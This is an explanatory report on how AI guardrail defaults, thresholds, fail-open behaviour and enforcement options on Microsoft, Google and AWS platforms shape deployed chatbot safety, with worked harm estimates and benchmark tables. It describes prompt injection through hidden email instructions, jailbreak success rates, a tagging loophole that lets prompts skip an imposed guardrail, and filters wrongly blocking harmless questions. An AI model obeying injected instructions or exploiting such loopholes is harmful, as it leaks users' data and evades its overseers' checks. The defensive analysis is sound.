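# How vendor defaults in safety tooling shape the safety of deployed AI

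## What is a default in an AI guardrail, and when does safety depend on it?

An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that writes replies to what people type. Many companies that offer a chatbot rent the model from a developer such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, often through a cloud platform, and build their own application around it. Such a company is a *deployer*, and the companies and software projects whose products it builds on are its *vendors*. The deployer can place *guardrails* between the model and the public. These are filters and checks outside the model that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and can block them.

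Every guardrail has settings, and each setting has a *default*, the value that applies when the deployer or user chooses nothing. A deployer can replace it with a stricter or looser value, called an *override*. Counting the defaults that deployers keep is not enough to determine how much of the safety of deployed AI depends on vendors' choices and how much on deployers' deliberate ones, because nearly every deployer may keep a setting that has little effect on safety.

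### The path of a request

Suppose a customer, probably a dog owner, asks the chatbot on a garden shop chain's website, "Which of your slug pellets would kill a dog?"

The question first reaches an input filter, usually a small classifier that scores the text for several kinds of harm. If a score reaches the filter's *threshold*, the filter blocks the question and the model never receives it. Otherwise the model gets the question together with the deployer's system prompt (standing instructions, such as to talk only about gardening) and either answers or refuses. An output filter then scores the draft reply. The customer sees the reply, a refusal or an error message. The input filter produces a *false positive* if it blocks the worried dog owner, and a *false negative* if it lets through somebody who wants to poison the neighbour's dog, though the model may still refuse to answer.

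Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, separates guardrails from *alignment*, the training that shapes how the model itself behaves. When the model itself refuses a request, the refusal comes from alignment. A customer may not notice whether the model refused or a guardrail blocked the request. But a company can change a guardrail without changing the model, so a deployer who removes the guardrail keeps the alignment.

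Agents take actions as well as write, so they need more checkpoints, and a deployer can cover one and forget another. The garden chatbot, for example, might look up an order or send an email before it replies. Microsoft lets its customers scan an agent's traffic at four points: the user's message, the call to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final reply. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for NeMo Guardrails, a software library that sits between an application and its model, describes a similar sequence of checks, including one for documents that the application retrieves before the model writes anything.

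Several parties can change the settings along this path. The model developer decides how training shapes refusals and can set some protections that nobody downstream can change. The cloud platform supplies filters, sets their defaults and decides who may loosen them. A software framework, the code that a deployer installs to route requests to models, has its own defaults for whether and when a check runs. The deployer has the widest choice but is often several people. On Microsoft's platform, for example, administrators can mandate minimum guardrails for a company's model deployments, while the company's programmers configure individual applications. The end user of the garden chatbot controls only the wording of the question. Users of a coding agent may have more power, because they can approve or reject actions through *permission prompts* before the actions run, and may be able to switch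 those prompts off.

When settings at two levels conflict, the one that takes effect is not always the one a deployer would expect. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a service that screens prompts and replies. An administrator can create a "floor setting" as the minimum for a whole project, but a programmer who attaches other settings to a single request overrides it. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail fully replaces the guardrail of the underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no violence check on tool calls, those calls aren't scanned for violence. A setting can therefore be an override at one level and a default at the next, because the programmer starts with whatever the administrator chose.

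### Four kinds of default

The most basic default is whether a guardrail exists. In Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, each agent application comes with a set of guardrails that the deployer can modify. With other products, the deployer has to find, install and connect one.

A guardrail can be installed and still not run. LiteLLM is a framework that passes requests to many vendors' models. LiteLLM's *PromptGuard* describes a filter that a deployer can install, configure and pay for, but that by default checks only requests that name it. A guardrail can also run and log its findings without blocking anything. Google Cloud's floor setting starts in this mode when a deployer connects it to Google's models.

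The threshold at which a filter acts is also a default. Microsoft, for instance, ships its content filter set to act at medium severity. Deployers who change the threshold can loosen a filter when they mean to tighten it, because the names of the settings can mislead. Unit 42 notes that "low" is commonly the strictest setting, because the filter then blocks even low-risk content. Microsoft defines its levels the same way, but its table calls Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", the reverse of what the definitions imply. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small student project, added safety prompts and a filter to a fixed model. The filter's "strict" mode was looser than its "mild" mode, since "mild" blocked replies with a harm probability of 0.5 or more and "strict" blocked only those at 0.8 or more.

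Someone also has to decide in advance whether a guardrail that stops working will let requests through (*fail open*) or block them (*fail closed*). According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow, and the deployer's code has to check the response for an error message to detect this. Among LiteLLM's integrations, PromptGuard fails closed by default, while the filter described in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open, so two deployers who use the same framework and never change the setting can get opposite behaviour.

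### Recommendations and fixed settings

A default differs from a recommendation in that it takes effect without anyone acting on it. Sometimes a vendor's default matches its recommendation. Google's *Safety settings* says the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models and advises deployers to adjust them only if their application consistently requires it. Microsoft's default and recommendation differ. It recommends that guardrails be fitted to each agent, "not applied as a single default", but its platform still supplies a default.

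Sample configurations act much like defaults because programmers paste them into their own code, but the pasted settings look like deliberate choices to anyone who later counts them. For example, LiteLLM's page on Cygnal recommends a block of settings that runs the check on every request, both before and after the model.

A setting that no deployer can change is not a default. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists protections against severe harms, including child exploitation and dangerous weapons, that stay on in every application. Vendors let only some customers change certain other settings. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to apply before they can turn its filters off. Anthropic instead gives approved organisations access to a separate version, Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1 but lacks Fable's additional safety measures,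 according to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Other customers cannot remove those measures by changing a setting.

### Harmful output and exposed systems

Guardrail defaults mostly affect harmful output, such as text that helps someone commit a crime or an action that an agent should not have taken. Defaults in ordinary computing more often affect exposure, meaning whether outsiders can reach data or servers. The usual cause of exposure is a *misconfiguration*, an insecure setting that either came from the vendor or was introduced later. The standard example is a database that requires no password.

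Evidence about exposed databases applies only partly to chatbots. An open database has no other protection, while a chatbot without a filter still has a model with some training to refuse harmful requests. A filter also has to classify ambiguous text and will wrongly block some customers, which gives deployers a reason to switch it off. Password requirements annoy people too, but they do not block anyone by misclassifying a harmless question.

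With AI agents, a failure to filter text can become a data leak. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the user's private messages to an attacker. If no check stops the agent, the attacker receives the messages.

### Dependence as a counterfactual

Safety depends on a default to the extent that changing it would change the amount of harm, if the model, deployers, users and attackers stayed the same. The *retention rate*, the share of deployments that keep a default, does not measure this by itself. If every deployer kept a filter that blocked only what the model would have refused anyway, retention would be 100%, even though changing the default would not affect harm. The total harm from unfiltered applications does not measure it either, because some of those deployers would have turned the filter off if it had been on by default.

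Take a filter that is either on or off. Some deployers, a share *a*, always switch it on. Others, a share *b*, always switch it off. The remaining share *q* consists of *passive deployers*, who keep what the vendor ships. The three shares add up to one. Let h_off be the number of harmful outputs per million requests without the filter, and h_on the number with it. If the vendor ships the filter off, the average harm rate is

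(q + b) × h_off + a × h_on

Now the vendor ships it on. Most passive deployers leave it alone, but a share *r* of them turn it off. (This strains the word "passive". They would have lived with an "off" default indefinitely, since a filter that does nothing gives nobody a reason to open the settings. A filter that turns away customers with questions about slug pellets does.) The average becomes

(q × r + b) × h_off + (q × (1 − r) + a) × h_on

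Deployers in groups *a* and *b* do the same thing in both cases, so they drop out when one line is subtracted from the other. The reduction in harm is

**q × (1 − r) × (h_off − h_on)**

In an example with invented numbers, q = 0.7, a = 0.2, b = 0.1, h_off = 50, h_on = 15 and r = 0.1.

| Group | Share | Harm per million, filter shipped off | Harm per million, filter shipped on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch it on | 0.20 | 15 | 15 |
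| Always switch it off | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| Passive, keep it on | 0.63 | 50 | 15 |
| Passive, turn it off | 0.07 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 1.00 | 43 | 20.95 |

When the vendor turns the filter on by default, average harm falls from 43 to about 21. If every deployer used the filter, the average would be 15, so the new default achieves about 22 points of the possible 28-point reduction. The remaining 6 points come from deployers who turn the filter off on purpose, which a default doesn't prevent.

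The value of *r* deserves more attention than it usually gets because it depends on the threshold. Suppose the vendor in the example ships a stricter filter that lowers h_on from 15 to 5 but irritates so many customers that half of the passive deployers turn it off. Average harm then rises to about 25 per million, from 21 under the milder filter.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares a small language model's responses with and without an input filter. With the filter, the share of harmful-labelled prompts that the model answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The safe prompts came from a benchmark that tests for exaggerated caution, so ordinary customers would meet far fewer wrongful refusals, though the filter did block "What is suicide?" Cognetti and Krishnamachari did not study whether deployers respond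 to such refusals by switching the filter off.

With small changes, the formula covers the other kinds of default. For a threshold, h_off and h_on become the harm rates at the old and new values. For failure behaviour, the harm depends on how often the filter fails. If it fails on one request in a thousand, a deployer that fails open lets through 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 extra harmful outputs per million requests. Failing closed prevents those but blocks a thousand requests per million, nearly all of them harmless. These figures are again invented, but they show why a vendor would choose to fail open. The result changes completely if an attacker can make the filter time out at will.

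### What goes into the numbers

The shares *q*, *a* and *b* have to be shares of traffic, not of deployers. Suppose nine of ten deployers are passive and handle 100,000 requests a month each, while the tenth handles 9.1 million and always switches the filter on. Passive deployers then make up 90% of the companies but only 9% of the requests. With the harm rates from the earlier example, and nobody turning the filter off, using shares of companies would give a predicted reduction of 31.5 harmful outputs per million, when the true figure is 3.15.

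A single setting can affect a large amount of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, yet a survey of configurations would have counted all of this as one. It also matters who had access. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, many of them without screening that could stop even less capable would-be weapon makers. Harm rates differ between deployments, so the formula should use the gap in the passive deployers' own traffic. If they mostly run hobby projects and homework helpers, an average over all applications will be misleading.

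The gap between h_off and h_on also depends on the model. The harm rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, multiplied by the number of harmful requests per million. If a hundred requests in every million were harmful (nobody knows the real number for most applications), Cognetti and Krishnamachari's rates would give an h_off of 73 and an h_on of about 2. These figures are somewhat high, since six of the 40 answers they checked were safe. The figures are also for a small model that refused little on its own.

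A filter prevents less harm when the model is better trained. Anthropic tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent, without the extra safeguards that the company adds in its products. The model refused 84.3% of harmful requests, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. A perfect filter could therefore stop at most about 16 more of every hundred harmful requests for Haiku 5.5, compared with 33 for Haiku 4.5. On 300 harmful requests about elections, Haiku 5.5 responded safely every time without instructions from a deployer, so an election filter would have prevented no harm on that test. If training reduced the invented rates to h_off = 10 and h_on = 3, the same change of default would still halve average harm, but it would prevent only 4.4 harmful outputs per million instead of 22.

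A small gap between results with and without a filter may also just mean the filter is poor. In Abdulkadir's project, an unprotected model gave harmful replies to 98% of 50 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. With the filter on, the figure was still 90%. Unit 42's tests, completed before March 2025, show how hard it can be to tell whether a filter is poor or the model is already refusing. Output filters on three cloud platforms caught two, one and none of 123 malicious prompts. Often the model had already refused, so there was nothing to block, but in other cases the filter missed harmful text.

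Finally, attackers adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a guard model let through 3% of attacks by one method and 19% by another, even though the second method had a thirtieth of the search budget. If a change of method raised h_on in the worked example from 15 to 30, the new default would prevent 12.6 harmful outputs per million instead of 22. Attackers also have the most to gain from beating a filter that thousands of passive deployers run at identical settings, because a prompt that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest. Measurements made before a vendor turns a filter on for everyone will therefore tend to overstate its effectiveness afterward.

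## What do the main guardrail products do if nobody configures them?

Suppose the garden shop chain builds its chatbot on each of the three big cloud platforms and never configures the safety settings. On Microsoft's platform, filters screen every question and reply. With a current Google model, the adjustable filters are off, but a few protections that nobody can disable still run. On Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from many developers, the chatbot has no guardrail until the chain creates one and attaches it.

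Each company sells models in more than one way, and the defaults differ between them. Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API, which programmers can call directly from their code, and through Google Cloud. Google's *Safety and content filters* gives the defaults for Google Cloud. Microsoft has one set of rules for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and another for catalogue models on "serverless" deployments, where Microsoft manages the servers. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes the rules for serverless deployments. The main reference for Amazon is AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

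| Product | Documentation as of | State without configuration | What the default covers | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Google, October 2026 | Filters present but off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | Only fixed protections against core harms, such as child endangerment | Any deployer can set the filters; nobody can change the fixed protections |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Google, June 2026 | Filters present but off, from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward | Only fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information | As above |
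| Azure OpenAI, text models | Microsoft, June 2026 | On, blocking at medium severity and above | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm; also jailbreaks, protected text and protected code | Any customer can loosen the threshold to high; only approved customers can turn the four harm filters off |
| Azure catalogue models, serverless, older portal | Microsoft, June 2026 | On, at medium for text and low for images | Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm | Any deployer, with a toggle |
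| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, July 2026 | No guardrail | No filter categories | The deployer builds the guardrail; an administrator can impose one |

### Google: from "Block some" to "Off"

In July 2024, Google's default setting, "Block some", blocked any prompt or reply that its classifier rated as having a medium or high probability of being unsafe, even if the deployer configured nothing. The filter covered harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Programmers could loosen it to "Block none" in their code. People who tried the models in Google AI Studio, a website for experimenting with prompts, could adjust the thresholds but not turn the filters off.

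By November 2025, Google listed "Block none" as the default for its newer stable models and "Block some" for most others, and it had added a setting called "Off". By October 2026, it listed "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

"Block none" and "Off" both let all content through, but the last step, from "Block none" to "Off", removes the classifier's ratings. Under "Block none", the classifier still runs and Google returns its ratings with each reply, so a deployer can learn how often the chatbot produces text that is rated dangerous. On Google Cloud, "Block none" is also a restricted setting that some customers cannot choose for stable models, while any customer can choose "Off".

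Google reversed its default filter setting between 2024 and 2026 but hardly changed its advice to deployers. In 2024 it described its medium filter as a baseline for most use cases and told deployers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently required it. In 2026 it gives nearly the same advice about leaving the adjustable filter off, on the ground that the models are safe enough by themselves. A deployer who followed the documentation would have had an adjustable filter in 2024 and none in 2026, so Google's default affects deployers who read the documentation as well as those who don't.

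Because the default depends on the model, a deployer can lose the filter by upgrading. If the garden chain launched on Gemini 1.5 without any safety settings, it got the default, "Block some", which is a medium filter. When its programmer later changes the model name in the code to Gemini 2.5, the chain loses that filter, even though no safety-related code has changed. If the programmer had written "Block some" into the code in 2024, the setting would have survived the upgrade, though it would have seemed redundant at the time. The classifiers on Google Cloud are also tied to the model. Google does not update them for a model it has already released, but may change them for the next one.

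Some official pages also still list defaults that Google has replaced. In November 2025, Google stated on a single page both that its settings block content of medium or higher probability by default and that the default for newer models is "Block none". In the Google Cloud documentation of June 2026, the list of thresholds gives "Off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, but the instructions for sending raw web requests still mark "block medium and above" as "(default)". A programmer who reads only those instructions will leave the setting alone, believe that a medium filter is running, and probably answer yes if asked in a survey whether the company filters its chatbot.

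Programmers can also pick up settings by accident from the sample code on the same page. The Python, Go, Node.js and Java samples set all four categories to the strictest threshold. The sample terminal command gives each category a different value, presumably to show the range: sexual content is off, hate speech is at the strictest setting, harassment is at medium, and dangerous content is at the loosest setting that still blocks anything. Two programmers who copy from this page can therefore end up with quite different filters, neither of which is the default.

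Google Cloud also has a jailbreak classifier, which is off by default even though it is free. Setting it to "Block none" turns it on, but it then only reports jailbreak attempts and does not stop them.

Google's always-on protections are narrow, and its descriptions of them vary by product. For the Gemini API, it gives child safety as its example. On Google Cloud, the fixed filters cover child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. The documentation for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. None of these lists includes self-harm. Google puts instructions for self-harm under the adjustable "dangerous content" category, which is off unless the deployer sets it, while Microsoft has a separate self-harm filter that is on by default.

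### Microsoft: on at medium, with gaps

Microsoft's classifiers rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity, and the default filter blocks medium and high in both prompts and replies. In Microsoft's examples, "I hate you! You are so stupid" is low-severity hate, which the default allows, while a statement that old people should not be hired and belong in nursing homes is medium, which it blocks. Medium-severity violence includes requests for instructions on a violent act against an animal, so the default should block the gardener who wants to poison the neighbour's dog, if the classifier can distinguish that request from the worried dog owner's.

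Microsoft's default checks vary with the type of model. For models that generate images, it adds checks for deceptive pictures of political candidates, depictions of public figures, studio characters and profanity. For chat models that accept images, it adds a check against identifying people. The default policies don't cover Whisper, a speech-recognition model.

Several protections that Microsoft sells are missing from the default. In December 2025 Microsoft listed three as off:

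- the filter for *indirect attacks*, meaning instructions that a third party hides in a document the model will read
- the check for *groundedness*, which flags replies that the source documents do not support
- the filter for personal information in replies

None of the three appears in the default set for text models that Microsoft published in June 2026. The groundedness and personal-information checks were still previews in December, which may be why they were off. The indirect-attack filter was a finished product, but it works only if the deployer formats documents so that the filter can distinguish them from the user's own words. Turning it on by default would do little for deployers who had not done this. Any vendor is limited in what it can achieve through defaults, because some checks need information that only the deployer has.

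The gap matters most for agents. An agent with no assigned guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, which is Microsoft.DefaultV2 by default. The published defaults for text models cover prompts and replies but do not mention what an agent sends to its tools or gets back from them. Microsoft lists unconfigured checkpoints as one cause of harmful content passing through tool calls. If an agent read an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages, as in the previous section's example, the default guardrail would have no check for that kind of attack.

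Any customer can set Microsoft's filters for the four harm categories to low, medium or high, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off or have them label content without blocking it. In December 2025 only "managed customers" could apply for approval, and Microsoft said it was not possible at that time to become one. For customers without approval, the loosest setting still blocked high-severity content. Any customer can turn off the jailbreak and protected-material checks, though some of them must stay on for the customer to remain covered by Microsoft's copyright commitment.

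This floor changes the previous section's calculation, which assumed that some passive deployers would switch off a filter that annoyed them. On Azure, most of them can't switch it off, but they can move to the high threshold, where the harm rate is somewhere between the rate with the default filter and the rate with no filter. A vendor that combines a default with a floor therefore preserves part of the safety benefit even among deployers who dislike the default.

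On Azure, the approval rule does not cover catalogue models on serverless deployments in the older version of Microsoft's portal, where the deployer can switch filtering off with a toggle, either at the start or later. The filter for these models also works only through one interface, the Model Inference API. If a programmer calls the same model through a different interface, no filtering happens unless the company builds it separately. The programmer may have chosen that interface for reasons unrelated to safety, such as existing code that used it, and would not see a toggle.

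Microsoft's default for OpenAI models has become stricter. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* listed the jailbreak and protected-material checks as optional and off by default in November 2024, but they were on by December 2025. Google's defaults became less strict over roughly the same period, so in 2026 the protection of deployers who configure nothing depends more on which platform they choose than it did in 2024.

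### Amazon: nothing until somebody builds it

A company that wants a guardrail on Bedrock has to create one, choose its filters, and then name the guardrail and its version in its requests to the model. AWS explains that agents, document collections and multi-step workflows each have their own place to attach it. If the programmer skips these steps, the request goes to the model without a guardrail. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, a guardrail must contain at least one filter and a message for blocked users, for which AWS supplies default text.

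It is less clear which settings are already filled in when a customer creates a guardrail in the AWS console, the website for managing Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* tells customers to select None, Low, Medium or High for each category and gives no starting value. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, from the cloud-management software company Turbot, lists console defaults of medium for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, and high for prompt attacks. But Salinas, an AWS employee, had to switch on both the harmful-content filters and the prompt-attack filter by hand in the walkthrough *AI safety controls at scale with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Both accounts can be right if the levels appear once the customer turns the filters on, or AWS may have changed the console between the two.

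If Turbot's account is correct, AWS's defaults influence even companies that deliberately create a guardrail, because AWS sets how strict the guardrail is unless they change the levels. A count of Bedrock guardrails set to medium would therefore include both levels that companies chose and suggestions they left unchanged, and it would omit deployers who never created a guardrail.

Amazon Bedrock also names its filter levels in the opposite order from Microsoft and Google. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a "low" filter blocks only content that the classifier is highly confident is harmful. On Azure, "low" is the strictest setting and blocks content of low severity and above. A deployer who moves an application from Azure to Bedrock and keeps the "low" setting will replace the strictest filter with the weakest one that still blocks anything.

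"Medium" means different things in different products. Microsoft's medium refers to how severe the content is. Amazon's and the Gemini API's refer to the classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to be harmful at all. Google Cloud's API uses both measures by default. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, while many readers would consider the second more severe. Three products that all ship or suggest "medium" can therefore block different things, even if their classifiers are equally good.

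A Bedrock filter can also be switched on but have no effect. When a program calls a model through the InvokeModel command, the programmer has to tag the part of the prompt that came from the user. AWS warns that the guardrail does not filter prompt attacks without these tags, so a company could have the prompt-attack filter set to High in its console while its chatbot ran without one. As with Microsoft's indirect-attack filter, the deployer has to mark which text to distrust.

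### Imposing a guardrail from above

AWS has given administrators two ways to protect against programmers forgetting to attach a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced the older one in March 2025. An administrator can write an access rule that names a guardrail, and Bedrock then rejects any request that does not include it. The programmer still has to attach the guardrail, but finds out immediately if it is missing.

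The newer method attaches the guardrail automatically. AWS made it generally available in April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). An administrator picks one guardrail, and Bedrock applies it to every model call from an account, or from all the accounts in an organisation. The administrator can exempt particular models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*.

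A programmer using Amazon Bedrock can add a guardrail but cannot use it to weaken the imposed one. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), Bedrock runs all the guardrails that apply and, where two cover the same thing, enforces the stricter one. This constrains programmers more than Google Cloud's floor setting or Microsoft's agent guardrails, where the programmer's choice takes precedence.

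Tags also create a loophole in the organisation-wide enforcement. Programmers can tag part of a prompt so that the guardrail checks only that part. An administrator can set the policy to "honor" or "ignore" these tags, and AWS recommends "ignore" to keep programmers from bypassing the guardrail. But the sample policy directly below that recommendation is set to "honor". If an administrator pastes in the sample, any team can tag one harmless sentence and the guardrail will skip the rest of the prompt.

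Mistakes in the policy are more visible. AWS says that if the administrator enters the wrong guardrail identifier, Bedrock does not enforce the safeguards, and the affected accounts cannot use the models either. In effect the system fails closed, so chatbots that rely on those accounts stop working.

None of this protects a company that does nothing, since an administrator has to set it up. It moves the decision from many programmers to one person, who may be more likely to make it. AWS's latest addition leaves the decision to programmers. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a way to run single checks at any step of an agent's work without creating a guardrail. The service returns scores, and the programmer decides what score is too high and what happens then, so the vendor sets no default threshold.

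Some deployers use Bedrock through another company's product and inherit that company's defaults as well. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* describes built-in guardrails for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. These guardrails are off unless the programmer sets the "safetyGuardrail" field to true.

AWS runs some checks whether or not the customer has a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated detection of apparent child sexual abuse material in images, which can block the request and lead to a report to the authorities. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, except for customers in a special programme that runs to the end of 2026. This monitoring happens offline, so it does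 not stop a harmful reply from reaching the user, though it may lead AWS to question a customer or suspend one that does not respond.

### Tools that a deployer installs

Guardrails sold or given away as separate tools also do nothing until someone sets them up. Llama Guard, a family of classifier models from Meta, does not screen a chatbot until a deployer downloads, runs and connects it. The open-source library Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails run the checks that a programmer has chosen. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores text for several kinds of harm, but the programmer's code has to send it the text and do any blocking. The French developer Mistral has offered a ready-made safety prompt, a short set of instructions placed before the deployer's own, but programmers have had to request it. For these products, the vendor mainly decides how easy it is to get started.

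### What remains when every filter is off

With no filter in place, the chatbot's behaviour depends mostly on the refusals the model learned in training. Google openly relies on them. It describes advanced models on Google Cloud, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, as designed to give safe responses even without filters, but warns that they can still produce harmful ones, "especially when they're explicitly prompted". In the earlier formula, a passive deployer using a current Gemini model has the harm rate h_off, which depends on Google's training and its few fixed protections.

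These refusals are also a default, because a deployer gets them without asking, but they come with no settings page. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* addresses customers whose legitimate work triggers them, such as police analysts who read threats or health workers who process notes from a crisis line. It offers no setting to reduce the refusals. Customers should check whether the model developer's rules permit their use, then test several models on their own material to find one that does the task. Refusals differ between model families and even between versions of one model, so an upgrade can change the level of protection even if nobody changes a guardrail. It can add protection, as Anthropic's upgrade from Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 did for coding requests, or remove it, as Google's did with the filter.

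Deployers can adjust part of the trained behaviour through the system prompt, whereas a filter, as Google points out, does not directly influence how the model behaves. In one of Google's code samples, the system prompt tells the model to "Be as mean as possible", and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In the sample output, the filter, at its strictest setting, gives the reply a medium probability of harassment and blocks it. The 2024 default, "Block some", would also have blocked the reply because it stopped anything rated medium, but today's default would let it through.

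A chatbot that is rude about the universe hurts nobody, so the example is a fair argument against strict filters. It also means that a deployer who never opens the safety settings may still have configured the chatbot's safety by writing a system prompt. Telling the model to talk only about gardening makes many harmful requests less likely to succeed, while telling it to play a cruel character may weaken its restraint in a category where no filter is running. Google's fixed protections, however, stay on whatever the system prompt contains.

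The question about slug pellets falls well short of those limits. An unconfigured Gemini model must therefore decide whether to answer, judging from one sentence whether the user is a dog owner or someone planning a poisoning. On Azure, a classifier screens the question before the model responds.

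## What does a filter at its default threshold catch, miss and wrongly block?

The classifiers that might screen the slug pellet question score text on different scales, and the scale limits where a deployer can set the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, converts the scores of four products to a range from 0 to 1 so that it can compare them. OpenAI's moderation service returns a number in that range. Azure's returns a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor returns one from 0 to 3, and Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, returns one of five levels from "unlikely" to "confident". A deployer who finds OpenAI's service slightly too strict at 0.50 can try 0.55, but Model Armor allows only three thresholds.

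The scores also measure different things, so the filters make different mistakes. Azure's default medium threshold is based on severity, so it lets a mild insult through no matter how certain the classifier is. A medium threshold on the Gemini API is based on probability, so it could block Google's example sentence about a robot punching someone but allow the one about a robot slashing someone. Bedrock's "high" strength blocks even low-confidence detections, according to AWS, so it catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

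Moving the threshold changes almost nothing about what some classifiers block. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that classifies content immediately with one that reasons first. 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were at 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.3 would block nearly the same content as one of 0.7. When false positives were limited to 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its *recall*, the share of harmful content it catches.

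### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are harmful. The table shows what its filter does at two thresholds. All the rates are invented.

| | Mild threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 70% | 90% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 700 | 900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 300 | 100 |
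| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 49,950 |

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even at the mild threshold only about one in eight blocked requests is harmful, and at the strict threshold about one in 57 is. The strict threshold stops 200 more harmful requests but blocks 44,955 more harmless ones, or about 225 for each extra harmful request stopped. Blocking that many harmless requests may be justified to stop requests about nerve gas but not to stop insults.

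The result depends heavily on the share of harmful requests. If 5% of the traffic were harmful, 88% of the same mild filter's blocks would be correct. A vendor that picks one default for everybody has to guess this share for applications it has never seen.

The strict filter's advantage also shrinks if it leads more deployers to switch it off, as in the first section's example. If 10% of passive deployers switch off the mild filter, the strict one stops more harm only when fewer than 30% switch it off.

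### What tests of real products found

No published test gives all the numbers needed to fill in this table for a vendor's default. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares guardrails from Azure, Bedrock, OpenAI, Guardrails AI and Enkrypt AI. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so the comparison is not independent. The paper does not state the settings of the commercial products. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.

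On a set of harmful requests that largely the same team had generated, Azure scored 0.01 and Bedrock 0.92. Azure scored 1.00 on three of the five harmless sets, while Bedrock scored 0.11 on a public collection of ChatGPT prompts. Many of those prompts have the chatbot play a role, as jailbreaks often do, which may be why Bedrock flagged them. Azure tended to miss harmful requests and Bedrock to flag harmless ones, but without the settings, one cannot tell how far this reflects their defaults.

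Unit 42 did state its settings. It switched on every safety filter on three unnamed cloud platforms and set each to its strictest level. It then tested the filters with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had all worked as jailbreaks before.

| Platform | Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
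| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

These filters were tested at their strictest settings, so at their defaults they would have caught no more attacks and blocked no more harmless prompts. Platforms 2 and 3 caught nearly the same share of attacks, but Platform 3 blocked about 22 times as many harmless prompts, including 95 questions about mathematics. Since both filters were at their strictest, the difference must come from the classifiers. A deployer on Platform 3 could loosen the filter to allow the mathematics questions, but it would probably then miss some of the attacks it now catches.

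*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the best successor by researchers with no ties to guardrail vendors. It covers 33 systems, including general-purpose language models prompted to act as filters. The input-filter test used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. The table shows six of the specialised filters.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Weakest category |
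|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | Hate speech, 85% |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | 89.6% | 20.3% | Cheating and spam, 73% |
| OpenAI moderation | 74.1% | 2.3% | Manipulation and scams, 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | Hate speech, 42% |
| Azure text analysis (one run) | 52.9% | 1.7% | Cyberattacks, 7% |
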